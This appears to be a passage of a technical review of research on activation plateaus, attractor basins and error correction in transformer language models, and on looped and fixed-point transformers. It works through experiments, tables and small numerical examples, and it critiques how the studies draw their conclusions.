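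Polytopes and stable regions can have different boundaries, because crossing the edge of a polytope changes the function's slope, perhaps only slightly, while crossing the edge of a stable region changes the output a lot. Janiak and colleagues compared their sizes using the 4,864 gates in the last MLP of Qwen2-0.5B. The sign of each gate roughly determines whether a neuron is on or off. Between one prompt and the other, hundreds or thousands of gates typically changed sign, while the output usually jumped only once. They conclude that a stable region contains many polytopes. They call their count a weak lower bound because it leaves out the other 23 layers and any gate that switches and then switches back.

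But the count only compares the two ends of the path, so all the gates that switched could have done so during the jump. This is a real possibility in the last layer, because the state there has already jumped by the time it reaches the gates. In a later experiment, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025, *Activation Plateaus*) counted switches at every step of the path, in every layer of GPT-2 Large, and divided the count by the distance the state had moved. This rate rose moderately at the jump. The rise should have been extreme if nearly all the switches happened there, so the plateaus probably do contain many polytopes.

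### Building a plateau layer by layer

The main purpose of Shinkle and Heimersheim's study was to find out which parts of the network create the plateaus. They used pairs such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", and measured

relative distance = |x − a| / (|x − a| + |x − b|)

where x is the state in the blended run and a and b are the states in the two ordinary runs. Unlike Janiak and colleagues, they recorded this at every layer after the blend. The plateaus developed gradually, with each layer making them flatter and the jump between them steeper.

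They also varied where the blend took place. The more layers there were between the blend and the recording, the sharper the plateaus. When they moved both points deeper into the model and kept the number of layers between them fixed, plateaus still appeared but were less pronounced. All the layers therefore seem to contribute, the early ones most.

Next they froze one component at a time. To freeze attention, they replaced its output in each layer with its average over all steps of the blend, so it no longer responded to α. This made little difference to the curves. Freezing the MLPs in the same way removed the plateaus completely. This counts against the idea that attention produces the plateaus by retrieving stored patterns, as a modern Hopfield network does. Attention could produce a plateau in principle, because softmax weights hardly change once one token has almost all the weight,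 but it was not needed in these examples.

Normalization might also explain the plateaus. The midpoint of a straight line between two vectors of equal length is shorter than either of them, and a change of fixed size can turn a short vector further than a long one. Shinkle and Heimersheim avoided most of this effect by rotating from one activation to the other while keeping the length close to normal. They then repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, the model's normalization step, and got almost identical curves. This version came from *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Khara and colleagues, 2025). It began as an ordinary GPT-2 and was then trained further, so LayerNorm could still have helped form the plateaus, with the MLPs taking over its role later.

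### Whether the plateaus are basins of attraction

One would expect a plateau if A and B were in different basins. For example, the neuron x' = tanh(2x) can be treated as a network of five identical layers, with A at 0.5 and B at −0.5. The blend with α = 0.4 starts at 0.1 and goes through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85 to 0.94, while A ends at 0.957. The blend starts 40% of the way from A to B but ends only about 1% of the way between their final states.

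A single steep layer could produce the same output without any gradual settling. If the first four layers leave x unchanged and the fifth computes tanh(23x), the blend also ends up 1% of the way from A to B. The output curves of Janiak and colleagues can't distinguish this network from the gradual one. Shinkle and Heimersheim's recordings can, because with one steep layer they would stay straight until the last layer, and in GPT-2 Large they did not.

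There is a third possibility, which those recordings do not rule out. Suppose each layer adds 1 to every positive number and subtracts 1 from every negative number. A and B then move apart, and the blend moves along with A, always 0.4 away from it. The relative distance still falls, because the distance from A to B keeps growing. The three networks give these values of d(α)/d(1) at α = 0.4:

| Layers applied | tanh(2x) in every layer | Four unchanged, then tanh(23x) | The two sides move apart |
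|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Only in the first network do the states gradually approach each other. The third has the same problem as the growing residual stream.

Shinkle and Heimersheim's explanation is compatible with the third network. They found that each MLP's Jacobian along the path was small on the plateaus and peaked at the jump. In their account, these effects roughly multiply from layer to layer, so inputs from the same plateau end up with very similar outputs. That would follow if the MLPs fed directly into each other, but in a transformer each MLP only adds to the residual stream. A small MLP Jacobian therefore leaves the states on a plateau about as far apart as they were, while the peak at the jump can push the two plateaus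 away from each other. Establishing contraction would require measuring the absolute distances between states on the same plateau at each layer.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, repeated the two-prompt experiment on three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved the activation around a circle that passes through two real activations and measured how far the state several layers later moved for each small change in angle. This speed was low around each of the two activations and high between them, a peak they call a velocity barrier. Pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones generally had no barrier between them and lay in one shared low-speed region.

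Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones almost perfectly. A randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair 94% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the model and how the researchers made the artificial activations. After one layer, the speed profiles of real and artificial activations did not differ significantly, so in these models too the difference builds up over several layers.

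Finlayson and colleagues call the low-speed regions attracting basins. But by their definition, low speed means that states come closer together *relative to* the surrounding regions, which would also be true if the surroundings expanded and the states stayed the same distance apart. The barriers are good evidence that the layers separate real activations from each other, but they don't establish whether the layers also bring a disturbed activation back.

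### Would any good model have plateaus?

A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post argued that plateaus need no special explanation. A model often has to give the same answer to slightly different inputs. For example, the answer to an exam question doesn't depend on which worked examples precede it, although each set of examples changes the activations a little. A model that answers correctly must therefore be insensitive to small changes around real activations. Training doesn't require the same insensitivity around artificial activations, because they never occur.

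Heimersheim agreed that this was to be expected, but replied that it doesn't explain how the model does it. Some mechanism has to keep a small change in an early layer from growing into a large one at the output. When Heimersheim pushed the twelfth layer instead of the second, the contrast between real and artificial activations disappeared, so the final conversion into probabilities was not causing it. Heimersheim therefore concluded that the layers in between must be doing some kind of error correction.

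The objection is compatible with the reply because the objection concerns why training produces plateaus, while the reply concerns how the layers produce them. But the objection makes plateaus weaker evidence for attractors, because any mechanism that gives similar inputs the same answer would create them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim now acknowledge that plateaus might not be a sign of error correction. Plateaus could instead reflect a more general learned robustness, or a tendency to move unusual activations back toward the part of the space where real ones lie.

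The need for correct answers also explains the flat parts better than it explains the steep jump between them. If the output stays constant over the first 30% and the last 30% of the path, it must change over the middle 40%, with an average slope of 2.5. Some of Janiak and colleagues' pairs had slopes above 10. A model can answer real prompts correctly without such a sudden change, because the activations in the middle of the path don't belong to any prompt.

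Some blends produce no sudden change. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) blended the input vectors for "apples" and "bananas" and put the blend in place of the star in "Are ★ red?" Llama 3 8B's answer shifted smoothly from "yes" to "no". This may be because the two words are so similar, as with "mist" and "dust".

When Marro and colleagues asked for the most common colour of the same blend, however, Llama 3 answered "green" in the middle of the path, as did Gemma 1 and Mistral. The model's ordinary answers for the two fruits were red and yellow. A path between two prompts can therefore pass through a third answer, which a picture with only two basins and one boundary would miss. The middle of the path might be a stable region of its own, or the model might be combining what it has learned about the two fruits. Marro and colleagues plotted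 only the probabilities of the answers, so we cannot tell from their results which explanation is right.

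## Whether later layers correct disturbed activations

On a plateau, a small change to an activation has little effect on the output. Later layers might remove the change or carry it along without reacting to it. A theoretical reason to expect them to remove some changes is that a language model may constantly produce small errors of its own.

### Why a model might need correction

Llama 3.1 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, but it presumably has to track many more than 4,096 properties of a text, or *features*, such as whether it is in French or mentions a woman. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the directions overlap slightly so that more of them fit. The activation x is the sum of the directions φᵢ of the features that are present, and a later layer can check for feature j by computing the dot product φⱼ·x.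 If all the directions were at right angles, the result would be exactly 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Because they overlap, each active feature also adds a small positive or negative amount to the dot products for other features.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Ball and the Box* that this interference has a typical size of √(k/d) for k active features in d dimensions. With 20 active features in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.07. This is harmless for a single reading, but if the model has a million features and the interference is roughly normally distributed, the least accurate of the million readings will be off by about a third.

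The errors become more serious when a network computes with these readings. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied networks that compute logical gates, such as the AND of every pair of features. Each layer of gates can enlarge the errors in its inputs, so the error may grow exponentially with depth. If each layer tripled an error of 0.05, it would reach 1.35 after three layers, and a 0 could look like a 1. They therefore insert a correction layer after each layer of gates. If each correction cut the error to a tenth, the first layer of gates would raise it from 0.05 to 0.15 and the correction would lower it to 0.015. The next layer of gates would raise it to 0.045, and the next correction would lower it to 0.0045. They prove that with these correction layers, a deep network of width d can compute with about d^1.5 features, ignoring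 logarithmic factors.

For a single feature, two ReLUs are enough to correct a reading r:

r' = ReLU(2r − 0.5) − ReLU(2r − 1.5)

This rule turns every reading below 0.25 into 0 and every reading above 0.75 into 1. Repeating it makes 0 and 1 attractors, with a boundary at 0.5. A network with fewer neurons than features can't give each feature its own pair, but Hänni and colleagues prove that shared neurons can still reduce the interference, though not to zero.

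A network that corrected its features in this way would have a stable state for each combination of features. If 10 of 1,000 features are active at a time, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations, so the network would have far more stable states than a Hopfield network with 138 memories. These would be "a few distinct ends" only in comparison with all possible vectors.

Unlike general robustness, the theory also predicts that a plateau will end sooner in feature directions than in others. The network has to suppress interference, which is spread over many features, but it has to respond to a large push along one feature's direction because that looks like a real signal. Hänni and colleagues call the existence of plateaus only "weak evidence" for error correction. Their networks also differ a good deal from language models, since they have no attention or residual stream, and their features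 are either on or off, with only a few on at once.

### The angle at which a plateau breaks

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction, which they call *feature-specific error correction*. They took the last token's activation x at layer 2, rotated it by an angle α toward a chosen direction, and ran the remaining layers:

x(α) = cos α · x + sin α · |x| · d

Here d has length 1 and is at right angles to x, so the rotation does not change the activation's length. They then measured how far the state at the second-to-last layer had moved and took the median over 30 short web texts. The *plateau-breaking angle* is the smallest angle at which this distance crosses a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest distance that the less effective direction could produce.

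Nobody knows a language model's true features, so the experiments used three kinds of candidates. The first was contrastive directions, each the average difference between the activations of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The second came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that breaks activations down into a small number of components. The third came from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. The controls were random directions, the directions in which activations vary most (PCA), and average differences between the activations of unrelated prompts.

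Directions can differ in sensitivity for many reasons, so the test compares each pair of directions with mixtures of the two. Let a be the part of a push along the first direction, divided by the push that would break the plateau in that direction alone, and let b be the same for the second. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fit the exponent p in

aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

In an even mixture, a and b are both 2^(−1/p), so the length of the whole push is

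√(a² + b²) = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

With p = 2, an even mixture breaks the plateau at exactly the same size as either direction alone, and the boundary is a circle, which has no special directions. With p = 3, the mixture has to be 12% larger. As p increases further, the boundary approaches a square, where only the larger of the two parts matters and an even mixture has to be 41% larger.

With p = 2, the network could not favour features even if it were more sensitive to some directions than to others. Suppose the response to a push is 4u² + v², where u and v are the push's components along two features. A push of length 1 along the second feature gives a response of 1, but an even mixture of the two features with the same length gives 2.5, so the mixture has more effect than a real feature. A quadratic response also has at most one independent sensitivity per dimension, so it can't single out a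 million features in 4,096 dimensions.

The results for Gemma-2-9B were:

| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra push for an even mixture, at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
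| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| PCA | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The contrastive result comes from 318 pairs of directions for concepts, natural languages and programming languages. It also held in five other models, at other layers and with other ways of measuring the response, with mean p between 2.24 and 2.63. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned contrastive directions into random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

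The effect is consistent but small, and for any one pair, a purely linear network could produce it. If two directions have partly opposite effects on the later state, those effects partly cancel in a mixture, and a correlation of only about −0.09 between the effects would account for an extra push of 4.6%. However, there is no obvious reason for effects to cancel more often than they reinforce each other, so such correlations should scatter the exponents on both sides of 2 without moving the median, but the medians for all three kinds of candidates are above 2.

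A small network with known features suggests how large p should be. It has 1,024 neurons and removes noise from inputs in which 2 of up to 16,384 features are active. For its true features, p was between 3 and 3.4. In one example, a push of 4.1 to 4.3 along a single feature broke the plateau, compared with 4.70 along an even mixture and 5.93 along a random direction. When the chosen directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the true features, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. The values in language models could therefore be larger exponents lowered by imperfect guesses at the features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the exact numbers because the small network has only two layers and an unusual activation function.

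They argue that even if plateaus have another cause, such as general robustness, the difference between candidate features and controls would still need an explanation. But a high exponent p is not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for the directions with the highest p found some that did not otherwise behave like features. The exponent is also limited as evidence about attractors because it describes the edge of the plateau, not whether a push that stays inside the edge shrinks from layer to layer.

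### Layers that cancel part of the previous layer's output

A layer can shrink a disturbance in the residual stream only by adding a vector that points against it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that such cancellation is common. Over about 100,000 tokens, they compared the vector each layer adds to the residual stream with the one the next layer adds. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the two vectors had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If they are equally long, the second cancels 20% of the first. Layers further apart mostly added vectors that were at right angles to each other or pointed in similar directions.

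The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, and the MLPs did most of the cancelling. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%, so it isn't a direct result of the architecture.

Patrawala and colleagues then multiplied one layer's output by factors from 0 to 2. As the factor increased, the next layer's output opposed the scaled output more strongly. When a factor of 0 removed the output entirely, the next layer's output sometimes pointed in the same direction as the removed vector and partly replaced it, mostly in earlier layers. This resembles *self-repair*, in which later parts of a model compensate when researchers remove an earlier part. Patrawala and colleagues caution that the replacement may have a different cause from the ordinary cancellation, because removing a layer's output puts the model in a state that never occurs in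 normal use.

To find out what the next layer cancels, they used its Jacobian, leaving out the part of the residual stream that passes through unchanged. An eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer completely cancels a push in that direction, and 0.5 means that the push grows by half. Among the directions in which the previous layer's output was largest, the eigenvalues clustered near −1 and 0.5. For neighbouring layers without the pattern, they clustered near 0. The layer therefore cancels some directions and amplifies others, as error correction requires, rather than shrinking the whole activation uniformly.

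However, these eigenvalues describe only the part of the response that lies along the original push. Patrawala and colleagues averaged the Jacobian with its transpose, which removes any rotation. Suppose a layer changes a push (x, y) into (4y, −4x). The layer rotates every push by 90 degrees and makes it four times as long, but both eigenvalues are −1 by this measure, which suggests that the layer cancels every push. Showing contraction would require measuring the length of the whole push after the layer.

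Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202", a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might remove the wrong ones after attention has brought in the earlier digits. They did not test this idea, but some observations fit it. Cancellation was more frequent for numbers, dates and punctuation than for words such as "sustainability", and the number of cancellations per token rose by about one for each additional 1,000 tokens of context. If the idea is correct, the cancelled vectors are a normal part of the computation, not disturbances from which the state is recovering.

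Cancellation between neighbouring layers isn't necessary for plateaus either. GPT-2 has clear plateaus, but it is one of the two families in which Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern. (The other is Microsoft's Phi.)

### Whether artificial activations become more natural

Finlayson and colleagues looked for a return more directly, by giving models artificial activations and following them through the layers. In addition to the velocity barriers between activations, they measured how much a block of layers changes an activation's length:

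growth = |F(x)| / |x|

where F stands for the layers in the block. They moved each activation around a circle in a random direction, so that its starting length stayed the same. Growth was modest in a wide region around real activations and much higher outside it. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones lay in the same region. But real activations often sat on a small peak within it, while the artificial ones did not, and at many layers they even became shorter.

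The difference was large at some layers and small at others. At the best layer of each model, growth alone separated these artificial activations from real ones with 96.5% to 99.7% accuracy in pairwise comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. At layer 4 of Qwen 3 8B, accuracy was only 62%.

The shortening is good evidence that layers cancel part of an artificial activation. In thousands of dimensions, an unrelated update would be almost at right angles to the activation and so would lengthen it.

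Finlayson and colleagues inserted artificial activations at various layers and measured their growth at each later layer. This growth gradually approached that of real activations. They interpret this as the artificial activations moving into a more natural part of the activation space, and therefore as error correction spread over many layers.

The residual stream can produce the same result without correcting anything. Suppose a real activation starts at (10, 0), an artificial one starts at (0, 10), and each layer adds (5, 0) to both:

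| Layer | Growth of the real activation | Growth of the artificial activation | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.12 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 14.1 |

The growth rates approach each other because the shared additions make up more and more of both vectors, but the artificial activation never gets closer to the real one. This example does not explain the initial shortening, so some cancellation probably occurs. How much of the artificial part survives is unknown, but measuring its absolute size after each layer would show this.

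In some experiments, Finlayson and colleagues isolated the MLPs by removing all the context except the marker that begins a text. This also avoids a problem in Fernando and Guitchounts' experiment on Llama, where attention could have restored a disturbed path by copying information from other tokens. The growth profiles were similar with the full context, but a model that normally processes whole texts might respond differently to a disturbance with almost no context.

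### Steering as movement between basins

Researchers *steer* a model by adding a vector to its activations to change its behaviour. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that cancellation might explain why this sometimes takes very large vectors, up to ten times the highest normal value of a feature. When they amplified a layer's output to more than twice its normal size, the next layer's ability to counteract it began to weaken. If activations lie in separate basins, another possible explanation is that adding a small vector leaves the activation in its original basin, while adding a larger one moves it into the next.

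Finlayson and colleagues first examined refusals in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Their steering vector was the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests. Along this direction, they often found two regions where the layers spread activations relatively little, with refusals in one region and ordinary answers in the other. When they moved only the activation of the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal region, the model refused to answer. The activations of the following, unsteered tokens also lay in the refusal region.

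The text already generated could explain why the refusal continued, since a model that has begun to refuse usually goes on refusing. Generated text can also help a model return to its subject. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines cases in which Llama 3.3 70B went off topic, wrote something like "Wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject. This recovery happened over several tokens rather than within one forward pass.

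Finlayson and colleagues tested steering more thoroughly with languages. At layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, they subtracted the average activation for English Wikipedia from the average for Chinese Wikipedia. Adding this difference to an English activation often makes the model continue in Chinese. When they gradually moved activations in this direction, the model's most likely next token was English in one low-speed region and Chinese in the next. (A map that included Greek showed three regions, and the English one was the largest.)

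If steering works by moving an activation into the Chinese region, it should fail when the push is too short or too long. Finlayson and colleagues therefore chose a strength for each token that would place the activation at the slowest point of a neighbouring region, where the state a few layers later responds least to further movement. If the only such region lay in the opposite direction, they did not steer, because the output was often already Chinese. They compared this method with fixed strengths and with the best possible strength for each token, using 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages:

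| How they chose the strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on 1,000 Wikipedia tokens | 68.1% | 74.8% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| By basin, for each token | 69.1% | 77.9% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1% | 82.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

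The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language. Choosing the strength by basin worked better than using the tuned strength on both kinds of text. It closed about two fifths of the gap in Chinese tokens between the tuned strength and the best possible strength on text unlike the tuning data, but only about a tenth on Wikipedia.

This is the closest result in ordinary transformers to the mouse experiment, in which a disturbance moved the brain's activity to another end point and changed the animal's choice. Finlayson and colleagues located the regions from how the layers stretch the activation space, without looking at the output, and the locations helped predict how far to push the activations. The regions are therefore related to what the model writes.

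It is less certain that the plateaus are basins of attraction. Finlayson and colleagues measured speed over only a few layers (16 to 19 in Llama), and the low speeds are again low only relative to their surroundings. Aiming for the slowest point of a plateau means aiming for its middle. That would work just as well if the layers moved the English and Chinese activations apart without bringing the activations within either group closer together.

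Part of the improvement may also come simply from adjusting the strength for each token, including not steering when the output is already Chinese. A fairer comparison would include another method that sets the strength token by token but ignores the basins. *From Directions to Regions* gives a reason to expect such a method to do well. It divides activation space into regions according to where real activations cluster, and steers by blending an activation with the centre μ of a chosen region:

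x' = (1 − α)x + αμ

The same α moves an activation more if it is far from the centre than if it is close. The method worked better than steering with SAE features in most of the paper's tests, although it uses no information about what later layers do to an activation.

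## Transformers that repeat the same layers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers on every pass, so fixed points, attractors and basins mean exactly what they mean in a recurrent network. Its update rule is

z' = f(z, x)

where z is the state (the vectors of all the tokens) and x is the input, usually the text after a few ordinary layers have processed it. In most designs the block receives x again on every pass.

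In Hopfield's network, the input only sets the starting state, which selects one of the attractors stored in the weights. A looped transformer receives the input at every step, so the input shapes the attractor. For example, suppose the state z updates by the rule z' = 0.5z + x, where x is the input. The state settles at 2x from any start, which is 2 if x is 1 and 6 if x is 3. If the network received the input only as its starting state, the rule would be z' = 0.5z, and the state would settle at zero for every input.

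*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) proves more generally that, for almost all choices of weights, a looped network that receives the input only at the start has only isolated fixed points, and finitely many of them if the state is bounded. Such a network can still sort inputs into discrete outcomes, as Hopfield's does, but the point where it settles can't vary smoothly with the input.

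### Solving for the fixed point directly

If a loop is going to settle anyway, a program can look for the end state without running the loop. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, observed that some networks with repeated layers approach a fixed point as the number of layers grows. They therefore defined the output of their model as the state z* that satisfies

z* = f(z*, x)

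and used a standard equation solver to find where f(z, x) − z is zero, much as Sussillo and Barak searched for states with zero velocity. The result is the same as that of infinitely many identical layers, provided that the loop would have converged. Like Sussillo and Barak's search, a solver can also find an unstable fixed point, so the output of a deep equilibrium model is not necessarily an attractor.

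This approach also makes training cheaper. Ordinary training works backwards through every layer to calculate how the error depends on the weights, so the program has to store the state after each layer. Bai and colleagues instead differentiate the fixed-point equation, a technique called implicit differentiation. Changing a weight w affects f directly and also moves z*, which affects f again:

dz*/dw = ∂f/∂w + (∂f/∂z)(dz*/dw)

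Solving this for dz*/dw gives

dz*/dw = (∂f/∂w) / (1 − ∂f/∂z)

For the rule z' = wz + x, the fixed point z* is x/(1 − w), ∂f/∂w at the fixed point is z*, and ∂f/∂z is w. If w = 0.5 and x = 1, then z* = 2 and the gradient of z* with respect to w is 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4. Raising w to 0.501 moves the fixed point to about 2.004, which matches this gradient.

With many neurons, ∂f/∂z becomes the Jacobian J, and the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of I − J, where I is the identity matrix. The formula uses only the final state, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps. In language modelling tests, this reduced memory use by up to 88%, often with slightly better predictions than comparable layered models.

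Many later models use the one-step gradient, an approximation that leaves out the denominator to reduce computation. In the example, it gives 2 instead of 4. The approximation becomes less accurate as ∂f/∂z approaches 1, and its justification assumes that the state has reached a fixed point.

### A language model with adjustable depth

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, without requiring its state to settle. Two ordinary layers process the text, a block of four layers repeats, and two more layers produce the prediction, so 32 passes give an effective depth of 132 layers. The state starts as random numbers. During training, the number of passes varied randomly around an average of 32.

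Two earlier training runs failed. In one, the vectors of all the tokens became nearly identical, much like the collapse in Geshkovski and colleagues' theory. In the other, the model learned to ignore the incoming state. A block that ignores its state reaches a perfectly stable attractor in a single pass, so 32 passes were no better than one.

In the successful run, more passes helped, and harder questions needed more of them. These are the percentages of correct answers on two sets of science questions:

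| Passes | SciQ (mostly recall of facts) | ARC Challenge (harder questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1 | 24.1 |
| 4 | 84.8 | 23.0 |
| 8 | 91.5 | 32.5 |
| 16 | 93.6 | 34.4 |
| 32 | 93.5 | 38.2 |

On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, accuracy rose from 0% with one pass to between 35% and 42% with 32 passes, depending on how strictly the answers were marked.

Geiping and colleagues measured how far the state was, at each pass, from its position after 128 passes. For many tokens the state settled. For others, such as the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette, it circled, and for a few it drifted steadily in one direction. The researchers suggest this drift could help the model count its passes. A closed orbit can be an attractor, as with the neuron that alternates between two values, but a state that keeps drifting has not reached one. When the researchers restarted the model from different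 random states, the state for the same token settled, circled or drifted in a similar way each time.

These were selected examples, and circling is rare. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, classified every token in the GSM8K test questions and found that only about 0.02% failed to settle in Huginn. The share was 0.14% with the long introductory instructions that Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots. These figures depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by eye, but the share stayed small with all the thresholds they tried. GSM8K consists of arithmetic problems, so Huginn probably doesn't generally rely on orbits to do arithmetic.

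### Which looped models settle

Blayney and colleagues compared four looped language models: Huginn, Parcae, Ouro, and a version of Llama that other researchers converted to a looped model after its original training. Ouro kept drifting, while the other three settled quickly.

Even in a settled model, the activations change within each pass. Suppose a block has two layers, one that turns state A into B and one that turns B back into A. The whole block leaves A unchanged, but the activity still moves from A to B and back. Similarly, each layer in the settled models had its own fixed point, and the activity followed the same closed path on every pass.

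Ouro is the only one of the four models that does not receive the input again on each pass. To isolate the effect of repeating the input, Blayney and colleagues tested untrained networks. With repeated input, the networks settled under most normalization designs, though not under Ouro's. No design settled without repeated input, although one seemed to when the researchers measured angles, only because its vectors kept growing. Settling therefore does not depend on training, as was also the case with the Continuous Thought Machine.

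Stability does affect how a model behaves when it runs for more passes than it did in training. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae in which a fixed number ρ controlled how much of the old state carried over to the next pass. They trained with at most 16 passes. Beyond 16 passes, the predictions stayed equally good with ρ = 0.25, but with ρ = 1 the state kept growing and the predictions got worse.

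However, a model gains nothing from additional passes once it has settled. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) compared five model configurations and found that only Huginn had learned a contraction. Halving Huginn's number of passes raised its prediction error by only 0.0018 nats, the usual unit for this error. The later passes contribute very little for most text, although average error can hide their benefit for hard questions, as the ARC results show.

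The tokens also settle at different times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that later tokens in Huginn often settle before earlier ones, and that a token's position has a correlation of only 0.14 with the number of passes it takes to settle. The model therefore does not finish one token before starting the next.

Knowing that a model settles also reveals little about how it reaches its answer. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) trained 64 small looped transformers that all solved their tasks perfectly at the lengths used in training, but their accuracy on longer problems ranged from 0% to 100%. Measurements at the fixed point, including the Jacobian, could not distinguish the models that did well on longer problems from those that did poorly, because the models had already computed their answers in earlier passes.

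### Attractor Models

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, built a language model around a fixed point. Their Attractor Model has two parts. The backbone, an ordinary transformer, proposes an output vector y₀ for each token. A usually smaller attractor module then refines the proposal:

y' = T(y, y₀), starting from y = y₀

A solver combines several recent states to reach the fixed point faster than the plain loop would. It stops when one more update would change y by less than a chosen fraction of y's length, or after a maximum number of steps. The model then converts the result into probabilities for the next token. Every intermediate y is in the same space as the output, so the model can also make a prediction from y₀ or any later step.

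The module receives y₀ at every step. In a small version of the model, this let 99.7% of tokens converge within the allowed number of steps, compared with 12.4% when the module received y₀ only as its starting state. Training uses the one-step gradient because the full formula improved the results only slightly and needed 4.8 times as much memory.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad compared the model with an ordinary transformer and with Parcae, using the same number of parameters and amount of training text. They measured perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as roughly a number of equally likely options, so lower is better. Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from its wider context.

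| Parameters and test | Transformer | Parcae | Attractor Model | Reduction from Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million, web text | 21.48 | 19.06 | 18.30 | 14.8% |
| 140 million, Lambada | 127.39 | 80.64 | 68.02 | 46.6% |
| 770 million, web text | 13.08 | 12.49 | 12.09 | 7.6% |
| 770 million, Lambada | 22.37 | 19.71 | 15.21 | 32.0% |

The paper's headline reduction of 46.6% is for the smallest model on Lambada. Parcae already achieves 37% there, so most of the gain comes from looping and a smaller part from solving for the fixed point. The Attractor Model also needed 25% to 31% less computation to train than Parcae. The paper describes the 770-million-parameter model as better than a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters and twice as much training text. It is better on Lambada, where the larger transformer scores 17.26, but not on web text, where the larger transformer scores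 11.95.

Parcae keeps improving up to about eight passes, whereas the trained Attractor Model performs best with a single refinement step, and removing its attractor module entirely reduces performance only slightly. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this *equilibrium internalization*, meaning that the backbone learns to output a vector that is already close to the fixed point. Settling therefore contributes almost nothing to the trained model's predictions, and the attractor seems to matter mainly as a target during training.

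Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also tested the approach on hard Sudokus and mazes, with about 1,000 training examples for each. They compared it mainly with two small looped networks made for such puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has two modules that update at different speeds, and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a two-layer network that alternately updates its answer and a separate reasoning state. For this test, they replaced the TRM's fixed number of updates with a search for the fixed point and used no separate backbone.

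| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| TRM | 27 million | 0% | 0% |
| Attractor Model | 7 million | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Attractor Model | 27 million | 91.4% | 93.1% |

The largest Attractor Model did best, but at 7 million parameters the fixed-point version was clearly worse than the TRM, so solving for a fixed point does not help at every size. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad suggest that it keeps larger networks from failing in training as the larger TRM did.

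### Wrong answers that settle

A fixed point is useful for reasoning only if it corresponds to the right answer. The justification for the HRM's one-step gradient assumes that the state stops changing once the model has found the solution. *Less is More* (2025), which introduced the TRM, objected that the HRM's state is still far from converged when training applies this gradient.

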